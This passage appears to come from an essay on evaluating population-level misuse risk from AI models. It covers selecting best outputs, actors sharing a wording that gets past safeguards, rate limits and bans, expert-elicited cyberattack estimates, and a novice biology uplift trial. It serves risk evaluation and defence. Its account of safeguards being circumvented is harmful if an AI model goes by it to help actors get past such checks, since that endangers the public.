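Increasing the number of outputs a hundredfold changes the result less than halving or doubling the average. For harm of this kind, the average is a decent starting point, and the evaluator should next find out how well users choose. But none of these inputs changes the result by much more than a factor of three, while the total scales directly with the number of actors and the number of views. Uncertainty about whether a tool will have 1,000 or 100,000 malicious users therefore affects the estimate much more than selection does.

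The results differ for rare, extreme outputs, such as images that fool at least 90% of viewers. The tool should produce about two of these among its 200,000 outputs, with an 89% chance of at least one. Making ten times as many outputs raises the expected number to 22. Doubling the spread while keeping the same average raises it to about 1,900, and halving the spread reduces it to almost zero.

### Actors who copy one another

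The worked case treats actors as independent, but people share what works. Suppose an ordinary harmful request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and one actor in 1,000 finds a wording that succeeds half the time. If 10,000 actors make one attempt each and don't share what they find, about 15 succeed. If a fifth of them copy the better wording, about 1,000 do. The model is the same in both cases, but an evaluator who measured the average rate before the wording spread would underestimate the number of successes by a factor of almost 70.

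Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build a population estimate that includes this possibility. Their basic formula multiplies the expected number of misuse attempts in a year by the damage each success would do and by the average chance of success. That chance rises with the time an actor is willing to invest, so they average it over the range of times that different actors would spend. They then subtract the same calculation for a world without the AI model. (In print, the formula for that world contains the success curve for the model without safeguards, but the definitions make clear that the no-AI curve belongs there.)

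They list independence between attempts as one of the formula's assumptions. As with correlated outputs, the expected total doesn't require independence if the success rates already account for how much people copy one another. But copying makes the total far less predictable. In the example, the same population has either 15 successes or 1,000, depending on whether one discovery spreads.

To see how fast such a discovery would raise risk, Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which the safeguards suddenly stop working for everyone. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because the simulated novices needed a long time to complete an attempt. They conclude that a developer who can respond within a month would be quick enough, but warn that a harm that takes only a few days to carry out would leave too little time. Their simulation also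 keeps the number of attempts constant, although news of a working method might well attract people who would otherwise not have tried.

### Bans, limits and scarce attention

In this risk model, safeguards delay an actor. If a set of requests would take 30 days with an unprotected AI model and safeguards add 60, the actor has the same chance of success after 90 days, provided they haven't given up. Clymer and colleagues also count account bans as added time. How much a safeguard reduces risk therefore depends on how patient the actors are, which no test of the AI model can measure.

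A limit on attempts is simpler to add to the worked case. If bans cut each actor from 20 images to five, the share of actors with an image that fools half its viewers drops from 61% to 21%. But the average posted image is only slightly less convincing, fooling 31% of viewers instead of 37%. Rate limits are much more useful against harm that requires one rare success than against harm that increases gradually with the quality of the output.

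Attention is also limited, so AI fakes may take views from hand-edited ones. Suppose that without the tool, people would have posted 2,000 hand-edited fakes with 100 views each, fooling 30% of viewers and causing 60,000 deceptions. The tool's 10,000 posts cause 370,000. If every post finds new viewers, the hand-edited fakes keep their audience and the tool adds all 370,000. If viewers look at only 200,000 fakes however many are posted, and AI images displace all the hand-edited ones, the total rises from 60,000 to 74,000 and the tool adds only 14,000. The first estimate is about 26 times the second. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and finding it would require data from platforms.

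### Comparing best with best

The hand-edited fakes in that example fool 30% of viewers because the people who made them also discarded their failures. An evaluator who compared them with the tool's average output, at 23%, would conclude that AI makes fakes less convincing. But among the images people would post, the AI fakes fool more viewers, 37% to 30%. Comparing the best AI output with an average human one makes the opposite mistake of crediting AI with an advantage that comes from selection, as in the propaganda experiment that compared the best of three AI articles with the only human article on each topic.

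Political advertising shows how much people can gain by selecting the best of several versions. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 of their own advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Because they had every test the campaigns ran on one company's platform, they could estimate how much the advertisements' true effects differ, separately from noise. The table uses the corrected spreads from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The last column is a calculation for a campaign that makes four advertisements, roughly the number per experiment in the archive, and correctly identifies the best. It assumes that true effects are normally distributed.

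| Elections | Average effect on vote choice, in points | Standard deviation of true effects | Expected best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

In 2018, an AI-written advertisement that moved opinion by three points would have easily beaten the average human-written one but lost to the one a campaign with good testing would have broadcast. The last column somewhat overstates what human campaigns could achieve, since real tests are noisy and one campaign's advertisements may resemble each other. But the campaigns couldn't easily have done as well without testing. Hewitt and colleagues found that theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive, such as its tone or its use of facts, explained little, and that features associated with success in one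 election often failed in the next. Their simulations suggest that campaigns should spend over 10% of their media budgets on experiments.

The same research includes a rare estimate of how survey results translate into harm per exposure. Hewitt and colleagues divide an effect measured right after viewing by about 100 to estimate the effect on an election. If a million people see a message that shifts survey answers by two points, applying the survey result directly gives 20,000 changed votes, while the converted estimate is about 200. That correction is far larger than anything selection adds in the worked case. However, it comes from American election advertising, and there is no reason to expect the same factor for a fraudulent investment offer or a faked emergency.

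### What experts put into the formula

Nobody has measured most of these inputs for serious misuse, so risk modelers ask experts to estimate them. The most detailed effort is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025). They describe nine kinds of cyberattack and, for each, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

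One of the nine covers criminal groups of about ten people who extort smaller companies by locking and stealing their data. Without AI, the best guesses are ten such groups, 200 attempts per group a year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, or $102 million a year. The modelers get the number of groups by starting with about 700 criminal affiliates and estimating what proportion are groups of the right size, attack companies of the right size and use the right methods. Their range is one to 40 groups, with 75 to 500 attempts per group. Multiplying the low ends gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000.

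The next table shows the same scenario for attackers with unrestricted use of the best AI available in late 2025. An AI model produced these estimates by simulating experts in five professional roles.

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
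| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total yearly damage, including ransoms | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

AI may still add to the damage even though the most likely total is almost the same as the figure without AI, because the two were calculated differently. The earlier figure is a product of best guesses, while this one comes from 100,000 simulated draws. Neither is the average damage, which is what a regulator would want to know. The distribution is so skewed that its average is well above its most likely value. If the total is roughly lognormal, the average is about $450 million.

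Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts who estimated the same scenario expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in places by over ten times as much. But the ranges may be too wide. One of the estimates behind the number of attempts, 350 a year, came from dividing criminals' known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true rate is 5%, the same calculation gives 700 attempts and the same number of successful attacks. Errors in the number of attempts and the success rate therefore partly cancel, so varying them independently exaggerates the uncertainty about their product.

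Another problem with these models is that they still rely on average-case evaluation. Murray and colleagues represent an AI system's ability by the hardest benchmark task it can complete in a single-sample test, and the experts use that task to reason about real attacks. A criminal with time to retry could get more out of the same system. In an earlier exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the organizers asked participants how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware if a given task was the hardest an AI model "can solve". Some asked whether that meant once or consistently, and in one attempt or several, and they then answered with different assumptions.

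That exercise also shows how much experts' judgment can depend on whom they discuss the question with. Seven people finished it, in two separate discussion groups, starting from a 25% chance of success without AI. One group came to see hard benchmark tasks as close to real malware development and gave high estimates. The other decided that real operations are too messy for such tasks to be informative and gave low estimates. More benchmark data wouldn't settle that disagreement, but directly measuring what people achieve with AI might.

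### What 153 novices can reveal about the best of 10,000

The largest such measurement is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modeled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time with their safety filters off. Participants could retry each task as often as they liked, so the trial measured what users achieve after selection and repetition, which is closer to population-level risk than any test of single outputs.

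Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help.

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would raise success from 6.6% to about 17%, so roughly one more novice in ten would succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

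A small minority who benefit greatly would be even harder to detect. Suppose AI turns failure into success for one novice in 100. A group of 77 has a 46% chance of including no such person. If it includes one, the number of successes rises from four to five, which nobody would notice. But 10,000 similar novices would include about 100 such people. If a few successes are enough to cause the harm, those people account for all of the risk, and an average over 77 participants provides almost no information about them.

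That argument shows only that such a minority could exist. Hong and colleagues looked for signs that AI helped some kinds of people more than others and found none. People who did better on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyze, but their advantage was about the same with or without AI. Five people completed the core tasks without AI. The most able few may therefore need AI least, and attributing their successes to it would repeat the mistake of comparing selected users with an average baseline.

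Participants' AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, yet heavier users weren't clearly more successful at growing cells. In at least one task, assembling pieces of DNA, the difficulty was choosing among answers. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones about as often as everyone else. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer. In terms of the worked case, their selector correlation was low, so generating more outputs helped them little.

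Novices gained far more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study done entirely on computers. Access to AI raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Retrying may partly explain the contrast, because it shrinks the AI users' relative advantage. If those were success rates per attempt, AI users would be 3.4 times as likely as other novices to succeed on the first try but only 1.5 times as likely to succeed within 20 tries. A single-attempt test can therefore exaggerate how much AI adds as well as understate how often AI users succeed. Retrying can't explain the result for the core laboratory tasks, though, because nearly everyone failed those despite eight weeks of attempts.

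In an account published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's organizers argues that such trials may underestimate real-world risk because many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well. The organizer calls for studies of experts, though experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Hong and colleagues also caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The models they tested are well behind current ones. The trial is good evidence that typical novices in mid-2025 gained little from AI in the laboratory, but it doesn't show how much a skilled user gains now.

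### What an evaluation should report

An evaluator can't know how many people will misuse a model, but can publish results in a form that lets others add their own estimate. The most useful addition to an average is a curve over attempts. For the invented image tool it would look like this:

| | 1 output | 5 outputs | 20 outputs | 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors with an image that fools at least half of viewers | 4.6% | 21% | 61% | over 99.9% |
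| Viewers fooled by each actor's best image | 23% | 40% | 54% | 70% |
| Viewers fooled by each actor's pick (correlation 0.5) | 23% | 31% | 37% | 44% |

Readers who expect bans to stop most people after five attempts can use the second column, while those worried about automated generation can use the last.

Along with the curve, the evaluator should publish the spread behind it. For yes-or-no harm, that means the number of harmful outputs for every query, including queries with none, which requires no extra samples. For harm that varies in degree, it means the standard deviation of true effects, with measurement noise removed. If different people wrote the queries, the evaluator should also report how much of the spread comes from differences between people, because that part limits how much one person can gain by retrying.

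Measuring selector quality takes a separate experiment, but a small one is enough. The evaluator could ask 50 people each to choose the most convincing of 20 images, then show the chosen images and some random ones to new viewers. If the true correlation were 0.5, this would measure it to within about 0.13, not counting error in scoring the images. The choosers should resemble the people who might misuse the tool. If those people would use a scoring model or test their outputs on a real audience, the experiment should do the same. The human-made outputs used for comparison should go through the same selection.

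Evaluators should report uncertainty in what they measured separately from uncertainty in what they guessed. The first includes sampling error and uncertainty about the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed as harmful. The second includes uncertainty about the number of actors, their patience, the reach of their posts and the harm per exposure. A single combined range hides how little of the uncertainty comes from the model. Evaluators can avoid the largest guess, the number of actors, by giving results per 1,000 malicious users. For the image tool, if each user generated 20 outputs, there would be about 930 images that fool at least half of their viewers, 610 users with at least one such image and 200 who post one.
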